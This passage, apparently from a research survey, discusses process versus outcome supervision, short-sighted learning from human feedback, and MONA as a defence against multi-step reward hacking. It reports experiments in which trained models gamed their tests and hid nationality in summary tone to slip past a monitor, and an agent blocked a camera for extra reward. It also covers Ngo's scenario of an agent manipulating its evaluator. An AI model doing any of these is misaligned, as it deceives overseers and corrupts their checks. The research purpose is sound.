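These tests may not measure a stable preference. Most of the models in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) showed no consistent pattern in how they traded delay against money. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, with a deadline that only the smaller sum would arrive in time for. The model still picked the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended mainly on the order of the options. Leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI chose correctly at least 95% of the time.

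A model's answers to a questionnaire may also be a poor guide to how it acts. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) found that preferences measured with standard questionnaires didn't consistently predict how models played games about shared resources. The questionnaires concerned money, fairness and the environment, but the same caution probably applies to questions about time. The paper's model of behavior also separates giving later rewards less weight from failing to plan beyond the next step, and either could explain why a coding agent patches too often.

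There is some evidence that a model's time preference extends beyond a single task. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, found a pattern in the internal activity of Qwen3-32B that separated short-term from long-term answers. Strengthening or weakening this pattern made the model more or less patient in choices about money, even though the researchers hadn't used such choices to find it. Training could in principle shift the same pattern, but the researchers didn't train the model.

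Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) came closest to running a before-and-after test in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*. They trained four models to match a character who avoids large financial risks, using 12 versions of a written description. They also trained the models on an unrelated character and, separately, used DPO on 600 pairs of answers to narrow questions about gambles. The table shows how often each model then preferred a smaller immediate reward to a larger later one.

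| Model | Before | Risk-averse character (average) | Unrelated character | DPO on gambles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55% | 68% | 63% | 50% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 25% | 43% | 28% | 30% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 33% | 72% | 53% | 36% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7% | 26% | 6% | 7% |

So training aimed at one disposition can make a model choose quick rewards more often, even though nobody rewarded it for doing so. In the two Qwen models, some of the increase also appeared with the unrelated character, so the method itself may be partly responsible. The models also may not have become impatient. In the description they were given, extra money loses its value so quickly that $1,000 is worth less than 1% more than $500. A character with those values would choose the smaller, earlier sum even if it disliked waiting only slightly.

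This training also differed from RLHF because the models learned from a written description, not from anyone's approval. DPO on gambles is more like ordinary preference training, and it hardly changed the models' time preferences. But it also hardly changed the two Gemma models' attitude to risk on reworded versions of the gambles, so it may have been too weak to generalize. RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of prompts on many subjects, and if evaluators were short-sighted across all of them, the model would be far more likely to learn a general rule.

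## Marking each step against marking the result

An evaluator who scores a finished answer has to guess what happens after it, and how much they have to guess depends on what the developer asks them to mark. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result, so a detour that led to a good result gets credit. Process supervision gives feedback on each step, often before anyone knows where the step leads, so it seems likely to discourage detours. Researchers have tested both most thoroughly in mathematics, where a computer can check the final answer and the benefit of a useful preparatory step usually appears within the same solution.

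### Two early comparisons

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. One version of their language model was trained to imitate worked solutions written by people, a form of process supervision. Another was given five worked examples in its prompt and then trained on its own solutions that reached the right answer. Each version made 96 attempts at every test problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model trained on final answers selected the answer.

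| Training | Choice among attempts | Wrong final answer | Faulty step behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Right answers only | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |

The two kinds of training led to nearly the same number of right answers, but after training on answers alone, more of those answers came from faulty reasoning. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time, and the model has to work out how many masks he uses in two days. A model trained on answers alone wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still arrived at 12, the correct answer. The figures for faulty steps are uncertain because the people checking the steps often disagreed.

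*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems, from a dataset called MATH, and far more feedback. Evaluators hired for OpenAI's study labeled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. The researchers used these labels to train a process reward model, which scores each step, and compared it with an outcome reward model, which predicts whether the final answer is right. Choosing from 1,860 solutions to each problem, the process reward model picked a correct one 78.2% of the time. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from, it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

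The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, but process supervision also did better in a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both, in which the large process reward model replaced the human evaluators. Lightman and colleagues never trained the model that wrote the solutions on either kind of feedback, so their results show which reward model is better at choosing a solution, but not what a policy would learn from either one.

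### How developers train reasoning models now

Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to train reasoning models, and human step labels did not become the main method. Lambert calls RLVR the newest part of the training that comes after a model has learned to predict text. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. According to *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), current methods give every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt the same credit for the outcome. Leading companies don't publish their full training methods, so some may add step rewards.

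A common algorithm, GRPO, compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, give its formula:

Credit = (reward of this attempt − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every token in a successful attempt then gets +1.73, and every token in a failed one gets −0.58. RLVR doesn't discount later rewards within a single attempt, so if an attempt begins with a blunder but recovers and reaches the right answer, every token gets +1.73, including those in the blunder.

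### What a step label can mean

A step label can describe whether the step is correct, or how much the step changes the chance of eventually getting the right answer. Researchers use the term "process reward model" for both, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) and *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) point out.

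Suppose a model has to find the last digit of 3¹⁰⁰ and has a 50% chance of succeeding. It might list powers of 3 as 3, 9, 27, 81 and 253. The last number should be 243, but the list still shows the final digits starting to repeat, which is the key to the problem. Say this raises the chance of success to 70%. The model might instead write that it needs the last digit of 3¹⁰⁰, which is true but doesn't raise its chance of success.

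| Step | Chance before | Chance after | Is it correct? | Change in chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the powers, with an error | 0.5 | 0.7 | No (0) | +0.2 |
| Restates the question | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes (1) | 0 |

The two labels rank these steps in opposite order. A correctness label is like partial return in the clip experiments, since it reflects only what is inside the step. The change in the chance of success is like the advantage, except that a particular model, rather than a perfect one, is assumed to finish the solution.

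Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that step rewards should measure this change, which they call progress. They write that a model may need simple, repetitive or even incorrect steps to discover an answer, so rewarding correctness alone can hold it back. They also distinguish progress from the chance of success. If one step lowers a solution's chance of success from 0.60 to 0.55 and another raises a different solution's chance from 0.20 to 0.40, a search that keeps the solution with the higher chance will keep the first, even though its latest step lowered that chance. They therefore combine progress with the chance of success. Compared with an outcome reward model, this made searching for solutions over 8% more accurate and reinforcement learning over 6% more accurate.

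The evaluators in Lightman and colleagues' study marked a step positive if it was correct and moved toward the solution, neutral if it was correct but did not, and negative otherwise. When scoring solutions, the researchers counted neutral steps as positive, so they ignored whether a correct step made progress. This distinction hardly mattered for choosing among finished solutions, since counting neutral steps as negative gave 77.4% of problems solved instead of 78.2%. It mattered more in an early phase, when solutions continued step by step from whatever the evaluators had approved. Many of these solutions got stuck in neutral steps that were reasonable but made very slow progress. A policy that picks each step for its correctness could get stuck in the same way.

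Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, add the two kinds of score together:

Score = correctness so far + β × chance of success

On a test of finding errors, a model of correctness did better early in a solution, a model of future success did better later, and the combination beat both. But the combination doesn't guarantee credit for exploration. If correctness counts as 0 or 1, β has to exceed 5 before the flawed list of powers outscores the restated question.

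### Stopping at the first mistake

Evaluators in the large OpenAI study stopped labeling a solution at its first bad step. This kept the comparison with outcome supervision simple and saved work, because one mistake is enough to show that a solution is flawed. Duan and colleagues also stop there, since it is hard to define what makes later steps correct. For example, if a model miscounts 12 eggs as 13 and then says that half of them is 6.5, the division is right but the result is useless.

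Uesato and colleagues instead labeled every step after the first major mistake as incorrect. They defined a major mistake as a step that contains false information or that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. A logically valid step that leads into a dead end is therefore a major mistake, and the steps that backtrack out of the dead end are also labeled incorrect.

The usual way of scoring a whole solution has the same problem. Lightman and colleagues multiply the probabilities that each step is correct, so no later step can raise the score. If a reward model gives sound steps 0.95 and a mistake 0.05, five sound steps score 0.77, and four sound steps with one mistake score 0.041. Adding a step that finds and fixes the mistake lowers the score to 0.039.

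This wouldn't matter if a mistake always led to a wrong answer. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) assumes this in its formal definition, which says that any solution containing an incorrect step ends in a wrong answer. Taken literally, the definition doesn't count a mistake that the model later corrects. The assumption suited older models, which seldom reconsidered their work, but current reasoning models often reconsider theirs.

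In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) tested what this does to reward models. They collected two sets of solutions with correct final answers, one with no errors and one with errors that the model had then corrected. The table shows how often three publicly available process reward models accepted the solutions in each set as correct.

| Reward model | No errors | Corrected errors |
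|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

A developer who used the last of these to select training examples would discard 73% of the solutions that recovered from an error. The remaining examples would include few recoveries, so a policy trained on them might learn to avoid any approach that risks a visible mistake. This effect is a prediction, because Yang and colleagues didn't train a policy this way.

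### Credit for recovery, and wasted backtracking

Yang and colleagues changed the labeling rules to give credit for recovering from errors. A step that builds on an earlier error still counts as incorrect, but a step that fixes the error or starts a new approach without it counts as correct. They had a language model apply these rules and trained a reward model on 1.7 million labeled examples. When the reward model chose among 64 solutions, its choice was right on 81.6% of the MATH test problems, compared with 77.8% for the best alternative. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult competition, it only tied with the best alternative.

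*Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) similarly separates steps that reflect on a mistake from steps that continue it. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) limits its main method to reasoning without backtracking, but suggests extending it by having the evaluator judge only the argument that remains after the model withdraws its failed attempts.

These changes mostly give credit for the repair. The flawed list of powers would still count as incorrect under Yang and colleagues' rules, but the next step would now get credit for using the pattern. This marking is fair if the mistake was only a setback, but it undervalues exploration that made the next step possible. Judging only the final argument goes further by removing the penalty for a failed attempt once the model has withdrawn it, but it would still give no credit for what the model learned from that attempt.

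Some backtracking is wasteful. Liu and colleagues found that ordinary RLVR made correct solutions longer while much of their content stayed unhelpful. They then trained a model further, basing the reward for a correct answer on the steps that led to it. Another language model labeled each step as useful, mechanical, redundant, a reversion or an error, and every label except "useful" lowered the reward. On one set of training problems, the average attempt shrank from 6,948 to 5,815 tokens, while average accuracy stayed about the same (65.9% before and 66.4% after).

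That experiment penalized length and several kinds of step at once, so it can't show how much of the saving came from less backtracking. Its reward was also fairly unlikely to discourage useful detours, because a wrong answer always got 0 and a right one got more than 0 as long as it contained a useful step. Turning back in order to succeed therefore still scored higher than failing. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) compared models taught to backtrack with models that learned from correct solutions alone, using two structured games, and found that searching one path after another can limit a model's reasoning.

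### Finishing the solution many times

A developer can measure a step's effect on the chance of success by having a model finish the solution from that point many times and counting how often it gets the right answer. Chen and colleagues use eight completions per step. If M of N completions succeed, the step's soft label is M/N. Its hard label is 1 if any completion succeeds and 0 if none does.

The estimate is rough with so few completions. If the true chance is p, the standard error of a soft label is:

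Standard error = √(p(1 − p)/N)

For p = 0.5 and N = 8, the standard error is 0.18, nearly as large as the flawed list of powers' 0.2 lead over the restated question. Comparing the two steps involves two estimates, so the standard error of the difference is 0.24. The list would score higher only about 72% of the time, tie 14% of the time and score lower 14% of the time. A hundred completions per step would reduce the standard error of the difference to about 0.07.

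Hard labels remove almost all of this difference. When each completion has a 50% chance of success, at least one of eight succeeds 99.6% of the time, so both steps almost always get a 1. Even a step that leaves only a 10% chance of success gets a 1 more than half the time.

More completions reduce noise but not bias from the model that does the completing. Suppose a weak model can solve a problem 20% of the time by laborious arithmetic. After a clever substitution, a strong model would solve it 80% of the time, but the weak model can't use the substitution well and would solve it only 5% of the time. Measured with the weak model, the substitution has a progress of −0.15. With eight completions, its hard label will be 0 about two thirds of the time, and with 800 completions, its soft label will be close to 0.05. The weak model is like an evaluator with a low w, since its completions don't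 reflect a benefit that a better successor would realize.

That low value is accurate if the weak model is also the one being trained, because for now the substitution does make it fail more often. But training on that value will make the model try the substitution less, so it will get little practice at a skill that looks useless at first but would help after more training.

A completing model can also be too strong. If it can succeed from almost anywhere, useful and useless steps alike leave its chances unchanged and get no credit. Setlur and colleagues conclude that the completing model should differ from the model in training but still find some of its steps more useful than others. They suggest letting the model in training make several attempts and keeping the best. If its chance of success on one attempt is p, its chance of succeeding at least once in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With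 K = 4, a step that raises p from 0.05 to 0.10 raises this chance from 0.19 to 0.34, which makes the improvement easier to detect. On an easy problem, the same method shrinks the improvement, so a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 becomes a rise from 0.94 to 0.99.

Yang and colleagues had two models complete the same solutions, and the hard labels from the two models agreed on only 79% of the steps. Agreement was lower for longer solutions. Labeling about a million steps this way took around 23,000 hours on A100 chips.

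The disagreement over what a label means becomes clear when a completion corrects an earlier mistake. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) treats a flawed step with a high success rate as mislabeled, and uses a language model to check whether the mistake was corrected later. This is sensible if the label is supposed to mean "correct". But if it is supposed to measure the chance of success, the original label was right, and changing it discards the information that the mistake was recoverable.

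### What marking only the result costs

Outcome supervision avoids these disputes about individual steps, and a program that checks answers is hard to exploit. But a model often learns nothing from outcome supervision on difficult problems. If it has a 2% chance of success, all eight attempts will fail about 85% of the time. Every reward is then 0, so GRPO has no differences to learn from, even if one attempt was a single step from the answer.

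Liu and colleagues addressed this by breaking hard problems into a chain of smaller questions and rewarding each correct answer. To stop the model from guessing, they gave credit for a later answer only if all the earlier ones were right. This is also a first-error rule, but it is easier to defend here because it applies to prerequisites the model needs. Average accuracy rose from 55.8% with ordinary RLVR to 65.9% with this method.

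A single mark at the end also makes it hard to tell which step mattered. *InT* (2026) found that more than 60% of the first errors in failed attempts came after the 50th step. RLVR penalizes all the sound steps before such an error as much as the error itself. This evens out across many attempts, because useful steps turn up more often in successful ones. In the example of the powers of 3, it would take about 46 attempts through each step before the difference of 0.2 was twice its standard error. *Credit Assignment with Resets* makes this more efficient. In its best method, the model locates the error in a failed attempt, goes back to that point and tries several new continuations, so differences in the results reflect what it did from there on.

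Outcome supervision can also reward unsound reasoning. A guess on a question with four options is right a quarter of the time, and every step leading to it earns credit. This resembles outcome bias in people, and a similar bias can affect an evaluator who checks each step but knows the answer. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the correct answer while it checked solutions. The model tended to approve flawed steps in solutions with the right answer and reject sound steps in solutions with the wrong one. The training data it produced was slightly better when they withheld the answer and took a majority vote over 16 separate checks of each step.

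Rahman and colleagues then replaced the answer key with a reward model trained on those checks. A model trained this way solved 47.4% of problems on average, compared with 43.9% for one trained with RLVR. The reward model wrote out its reasons for judging each step but gave one reward for the whole solution. When the reward model gave no reasons, the trained model solved only 44.1%, so step labels alone made little difference.

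*VeriGate* (2026) warns that a policy can exploit the errors of a process reward model, as it can with any other reward model. Gadetsky and colleagues saw this happen quickly with a reward model trained on human step labels. Formal proof software, which *LeanPRM* (2026) uses to check steps when creating training labels, should be harder to exploit. It can confirm that a step is valid, but a valid step may still make no progress toward the solution.

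### When step marking penalizes a delayed payoff

A correctness label doesn't penalize a step merely because its benefit comes later. If a model proves a minor result that it uses ten lines later, the proof gets full marks because it is correct when written. But a correct remark that is never used gets the same marks, and multiplying step scores slightly favors shorter solutions. Ten steps that each score 0.98 have a product of 0.82, while twenty have a product of 0.67. Preparatory steps must make later steps noticeably more reliable to offset that loss.

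The penalty becomes serious when a useful step looks wrong. Such steps include trial calculations with slips in them, approaches the model abandons after learning something, and unfamiliar ideas whose purpose the evaluator doesn't see. The penalty is worst when training picks each step separately. In one method, Uesato and colleagues generated 96 candidates for every step, kept the one with the highest correctness score, and treated each step as its own episode. An exploratory step with an error would almost never be selected. The method still did about as well as training with an outcome reward model (12.9% wrong answers against 12.7%), but it was tested on grade-school problems, which rarely require exploration.

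Labels based on progress can give such steps proper credit if the completing model can build on them and there is a reliable check of the final answer. They also guard against inflated expectations. A step that announces a promising strategy may impress an evaluator, but it gets no credit unless more completions succeed after it.

None of these methods measures benefits that come after the task ends. If restructuring a program raises the coding agent's chance of fixing the current bug from 0.5 to 0.7, repeated completions can detect that increase, but not the benefit of 6 from making later changes easier. A patch and a restructuring that both pass the tests get the same outcome reward of 1, so outcome supervision has a w of 0 for benefits after the tests.

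## Training on approval of the current step alone

Even if training counts only the current step, a benefit that arrives after the tests have run can influence a coding agent if an evaluator predicts it and includes it in the score for restructuring the code. Researchers first trained agents this way on simple games and robots, where the method avoided a problem caused by too much praise. AI safety researchers have since proposed it to keep agents from learning harmful plans that people would fail to recognize.

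### Teaching an agent with two keys

In live training, a person watches an agent act and gives feedback, for example by pressing one key to reward it and another to punish it. TAMER, a method from 2009, uses these key presses to fit a model that predicts how much reward the person would give for each action in each situation. Because people take a moment to react, TAMER divides the credit for each press among the agent's most recent actions. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted reward and ignores any rewards that would come later, so its discount factor is 0.

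People have used TAMER to teach agents to play Tetris and to drive a simulated car up a hill. The car has to rock back and forth between two hills to build up speed, so it sometimes has to drive away from its goal. Driving away pays off only later, but a TAMER agent can learn to do it without any planning if the trainer understands why the car is going backward and rewards it immediately.

In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) noticed that other researchers had also favored short-sighted learners when people gave the reward. Programmers who write a reward function by hand rarely choose a discount factor below 0.9, but most methods that learned from human reward used a factor between 0.7 and 0.9. One method used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second later counted for about 13% of its value. They set out to explain why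 short-sighted learning worked.

### How praise can lead an agent in circles

Knox and Stone's explanation starts with people's tendency to reward more than they punish. In an earlier experiment by Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal, about 70% of people's feedback was positive. Knox and Stone checked the records of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents. All but one gave more reward than punishment, and the exception gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave mostly praise even though their agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game.

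Suppose a trainer is teaching a robot to reach a goal 19 moves away. The trainer gives a reward of 1 for every correct move and an extra 10 for the last one, but also gives 0.5 as encouragement for each move the robot makes around a small loop. The task and the rewards end when the robot reaches the goal. With a discount factor of γ, circling forever is worth 0.5/(1 − γ).

| Discount factor | Circling forever | Going to the goal |
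|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 10.2 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 25.7 |
| 1 | unlimited | 29 |

The short-sighted robots go to the goal, but a robot with a discount factor of 0.99 does better by circling, because finishing means giving up more praise than the goal is worth. To change that, the trainer would have to raise the bonus for the last move from 10 to about 40. With a discount factor of 1, no bonus would be large enough.

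In an experiment by Knox and Stone, people on Amazon Mechanical Turk taught a simulated robot to find water in a maze with 30 positions. Each person trained a robot with one of five discount factors from 0 to 1. Robots with higher discount factors reached the water less often. For 35 of the 42 people, the reward model learned from their feedback contained at least one loop with a positive total reward, so a robot that didn't discount future reward would have circled forever.

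Some trainers seem to have noticed that praise wasn't working. With discount factors of 0.99 and 1, most gave more punishment than reward, and one person training a robot with a factor of 0.9 commented that only the punishment key had any effect. But half of the trainers who gave mostly punishment still created a positive loop.

The car task had the same problem. Knox and Stone took reward models based on 19 people's feedback and used them to train learners with various discount factors. With a factor of 1, all 19 learners performed as badly as the test allowed, and with 0.99, 18 did. The learners that failed usually collected more predicted praise than the ones that succeeded. However, these people had taught a short-sighted agent and might have given a far-sighted one different feedback. The maze is a fairer test because each person trained the same kind of robot that the researchers evaluated.

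### Letting the reward continue after the goal

A far-sighted robot circles because the task ends at the goal. Knox and Stone therefore changed the maze so that a robot that reached the goal returned to the start and could keep earning reward. In the example above, with a discount factor of 0.99, repeating the trip to the goal forever is worth about 148, while circling is worth 50.

This largely solved the problem. Robots did well with every discount factor below 1, and Knox and Stone call the result with 0.99 the first successful far-sighted learning from live human reward.

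The far-sighted robots also adapted better to change. When the researchers blocked the best route after training, 9 of the 19 successful robots with a discount factor of 0.99 found another way to the water, compared with 1 of 14 with a factor of 0.9 and none with 0.7 or 0. Many of the far-sighted robots had apparently learned where the trainer wanted them to go, while the short-sighted ones had learned which moves the trainer liked. This is a drawback of one-step optimization, because an agent that knows only which actions people approve of may need new approval whenever circumstances change.

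The solution worked because the robot could recalculate the value of every position in the maze about 40 times per move, which is impossible in a large task. When the learner concentrated on positions near the robot, the median robot needed 250 moves to first reach the water, compared with 70 with the original learner. Early praise made familiar positions look valuable, while the value of unexplored ones stayed at 0. Knox and Stone therefore recommended one-step learning for practical use and far-sighted learning as a subject for research.

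### What people mean by their feedback

The circling robot treats praise as something to collect, but people seem to mean it more as a comment on what the agent has just done. Two later studies support this interpretation.

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan et al., 2017) found that people's feedback depends on how the agent has been behaving. In an experiment with a virtual dog, people responded more favorably to the same behavior if the dog had previously done worse than if it had done better. The researchers based their learning method, COACH, on the assumption that feedback measures how much better or worse an action is than the agent's current behavior.

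Suppose the coding agent patches 80% of the time and restructures 20%. If the true value of patching is 3 and that of restructuring is 5, the agent's average is 3.4, so restructuring should get feedback of +1.6. Once the agent restructures 80% of the time, its average is 4.6, and restructuring should get only +0.4. A learner that treated feedback as a fixed reward might then rate restructuring as less useful than before. COACH instead uses the feedback to adjust the current policy, so weaker praise means less adjustment is needed.

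In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) found across three sets of experiments that people mainly used feedback to tell the learner which behavior they wanted. They often rewarded each step in the right direction, even when a reward-maximizing learner could collect more reward by stepping back and repeating the step.

One-step optimization suits feedback that already includes the trainer's forecasts, because adding later rewards would count those forecasts twice. But it relies on the trainer judging each step correctly, so a trainer who doesn't see why a car is reversing will teach it not to reverse.

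### Using approval to prevent long-range cheating

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, uses one-step optimization to prevent reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way that the designers wouldn't want. Farquhar and colleagues are concerned with hacks that take several steps, where at least two actions are needed together and neither would be enough by itself. In each situation s, MONA trains the agent to choose the action a with the highest score:

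Score = r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is approval, the evaluator's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The evaluator has to make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

Training on approval of the current step alone can be enough to produce excellent long-term behavior. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the reward a perfect agent would go on to earn, then choosing the highest-scoring action at every step produces the best possible policy. If it equals the reward a human expert would go on to earn, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert, because at each step it can pick the expert's own action or a better one. Both results assume that the evaluator's estimates are correct.

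### Three tests against ordinary reinforcement learning

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A separate copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but ignored whether they covered the whole problem. The code's score depended mainly on how many of those tests it passed. The invented numbers below illustrate the incentive this creates when the model writes its tests.

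| Tests | Reward for the tests | Later reward for the code | Total in ordinary training | Total in MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.09 | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Trivial | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.09 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards trivial tests because they make the next step easier. MONA removes that incentive but doesn't add one for thorough tests.

After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training had learned to cheat. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote code that sorted the list. It scored lower on its own tests but higher on a hidden set of good tests. The researchers had told both models to act like bad programmers at the start, because Gemini was already too good at these problems for training to make much difference.

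In the second test, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the summary. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

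MONA reached about 0.4, and ordinary training exceeded that. The model with ordinary training had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described the finances of a Welsh applicant, whom it should accept, more favorably than the identical finances of an English one. When the researchers switched only the nationality on an application, this model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed. A monitor that checked the summaries for references to nationality found almost none in either case.

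The third test, Camera Dropbox, used a small grid where an agent pushed boxes into a hole. The designers wanted it to push in one box, after which a camera would end the task. But the agent could block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in for twice the reward. With ordinary training, the agent did this 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, it never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. When the researchers started with an agent that always cheated, training with MONA stopped the cheating.

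Camera Dropbox is also the best test of whether approval can replace planning. Each move carries a penalty of 0.01, and the agent usually needs several moves to get a box to the hole. Without approval, the agent had to plan further ahead to solve the task. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, one-step agents behaved as intended less consistently. The MONA agent's long-term skill therefore came from the approval, which the researchers had calculated from a perfect solution to the task.

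These are strong results against the hacks the researchers built into the tests. In the two language-model tests, both methods received identical feedback, so the difference in results came from whether later reward could influence earlier actions. But none of the tests required an evaluator to predict a benefit that was hard to foresee.

### Replacing perfect approval with learned approval

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried replacing the perfect approval with approval from simple learned models. One predicted whether an action would lead to the intended behavior, and the other predicted whether it would lead to cheating. The approval was the difference between the two predictions. The table compares Heath's best run with the original results.

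| Training | Cheated | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The agent with learned approval never cheated, but it also failed at the task most of the time, so it may have lacked the skill to block the camera. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most versions only once. Longer training might have produced a capable agent or brought the cheating back. The experiment shows that replacing perfect approval with learned approval is a substantial problem, even on a grid of 16 squares.

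In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. That advice is already out of date. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, reports that agents now often cheat on the automated tests that check their work and reason explicitly about fooling the grader. MONA would prevent only some of this. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't stop hacks that take a single step, such as writing the expected test results directly into the code.

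### Does one-step optimization make an agent safer?

Supporters argue that one-step optimization removes the incentive to set up a hack in advance. Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this by tracing which events can affect an action's reward. In ordinary training, the reward can depend on anything the action causes later in the episode, while in MONA it can depend only on the action's immediate result and the evaluator's opinion of it. The agent may therefore still benefit from misleading the evaluator about the present action, but not from arranging to mislead the evaluator at a later step.

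They also argue that mistakes in approval do less damage than mistakes in reward. A far-sighted learner will take many steps to reach a situation where the reward is mistakenly high, whereas a one-step learner needs approval for each step. In one well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle and collect bonus points instead of finishing the race. A person who had to approve each turn of the boat would soon have stopped approving the circling.

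The researcher Richard Ngo argued against one-step training in 2020. His first objection was that it makes feedback much harder to give. Suppose an agent sends an email. In ordinary training, the evaluator can give the email a reward of 0 and wait for the reply before rewarding or punishing the agent, and the learning algorithm will pass some of the credit back to the email. In one-step training, the evaluator has to decide immediately whether the email was a good idea. Similarly, a programmer can train an agent to play Go knowing only how to recognize a win, but an evaluator who approves each move has to understand the game better than the agent does.

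Ngo's second objection is that one-step training doesn't guarantee short-sighted thinking. For any approval scores, there is an ordinary reward function that leads a far-sighted learner to the same choices:

Reward = approval of this action − γ × highest approval available in the next situation

In the coding example, an accurate evaluator gives restructuring a 5 and the patch a 3. After restructuring, the easier work that follows gets a 6, while after the patch there is nothing more to gain. With γ at 1, the formula gives restructuring a reward of 5 − 6 = −1 and the patch a reward of 3 − 0 = 3, which are the rewards the example started with. An agent trained on the approval scores benefits as much from predicting how easy the later work will be as one trained on the rewards, so it might well learn to think ahead.

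Supporters generally accept this. Farquhar and colleagues write that MONA removes an incentive for multi-step hacks but can't guarantee that an agent won't attempt them for some other reason. The formula also helps explain why MONA worked in their programming experiment. With the invented numbers for that experiment, it gives thorough tests a reward of 0.09 − 0.6 = −0.51 and trivial ones 0.09 − 0.9 = −0.81. MONA thus acts like far-sighted training with an added penalty that cancels whatever the agent would gain from easier tests. The two kinds of training are equivalent only if the reward function can change, and here that change prevents the hack.

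Ngo also doubts that one-step training protects evaluators from manipulation. An agent might write a novel one paragraph at a time and plan to include propaganda. To judge whether the first paragraph will lead to a good book, the evaluator has to predict the rest, and a detailed enough prediction would contain the propaganda, which might persuade the evaluator. A vaguer prediction would be safer but useless for work that depends on details, such as choosing the right bolts for a rocket months before assembly.

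One answer is to give evaluators more help, such as from other AI models, so that they understand more than the agent they are judging. Evaluators can also judge some actions by rules and experience, without predicting every result. A senior engineer, for example, can tell that deleting a backup is a bad idea. It is still unclear whether this would be enough to train an agent for difficult work. The MONA experiments are good evidence of a safety benefit that Ngo doubted, but they don't answer his first objection, because the actions in them were easy to evaluate.

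### Waiting to see what happens before approving

Supporters also answer the first objection by suggesting that the evaluator could watch the full course of events before giving each action its own approval score. The agent would still learn from one score per action, but the evaluator would no longer have to guess. In the email example, the evaluator would read the reply before scoring the email.

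Letting the evaluator see the final result before judging each action gives up much of the protection that approval of the current step alone offers. Suppose an agent's first ten actions gradually mislead the evaluator into thinking the final result is wonderful. Looking back, the evaluator will approve of all ten, and training will strengthen the whole plan. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have done the same by passing the final reward back to the earlier actions.

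Farquhar and colleagues saw a similar failure in the loan test. They had a fixed copy of the model finish each application and used the result, instead of a prediction, as the approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to write summaries that didn't mention nationality but whose tone led the fixed model to use it. The agent was still trained one step at a time, but its approval now depended on whether the hack worked.

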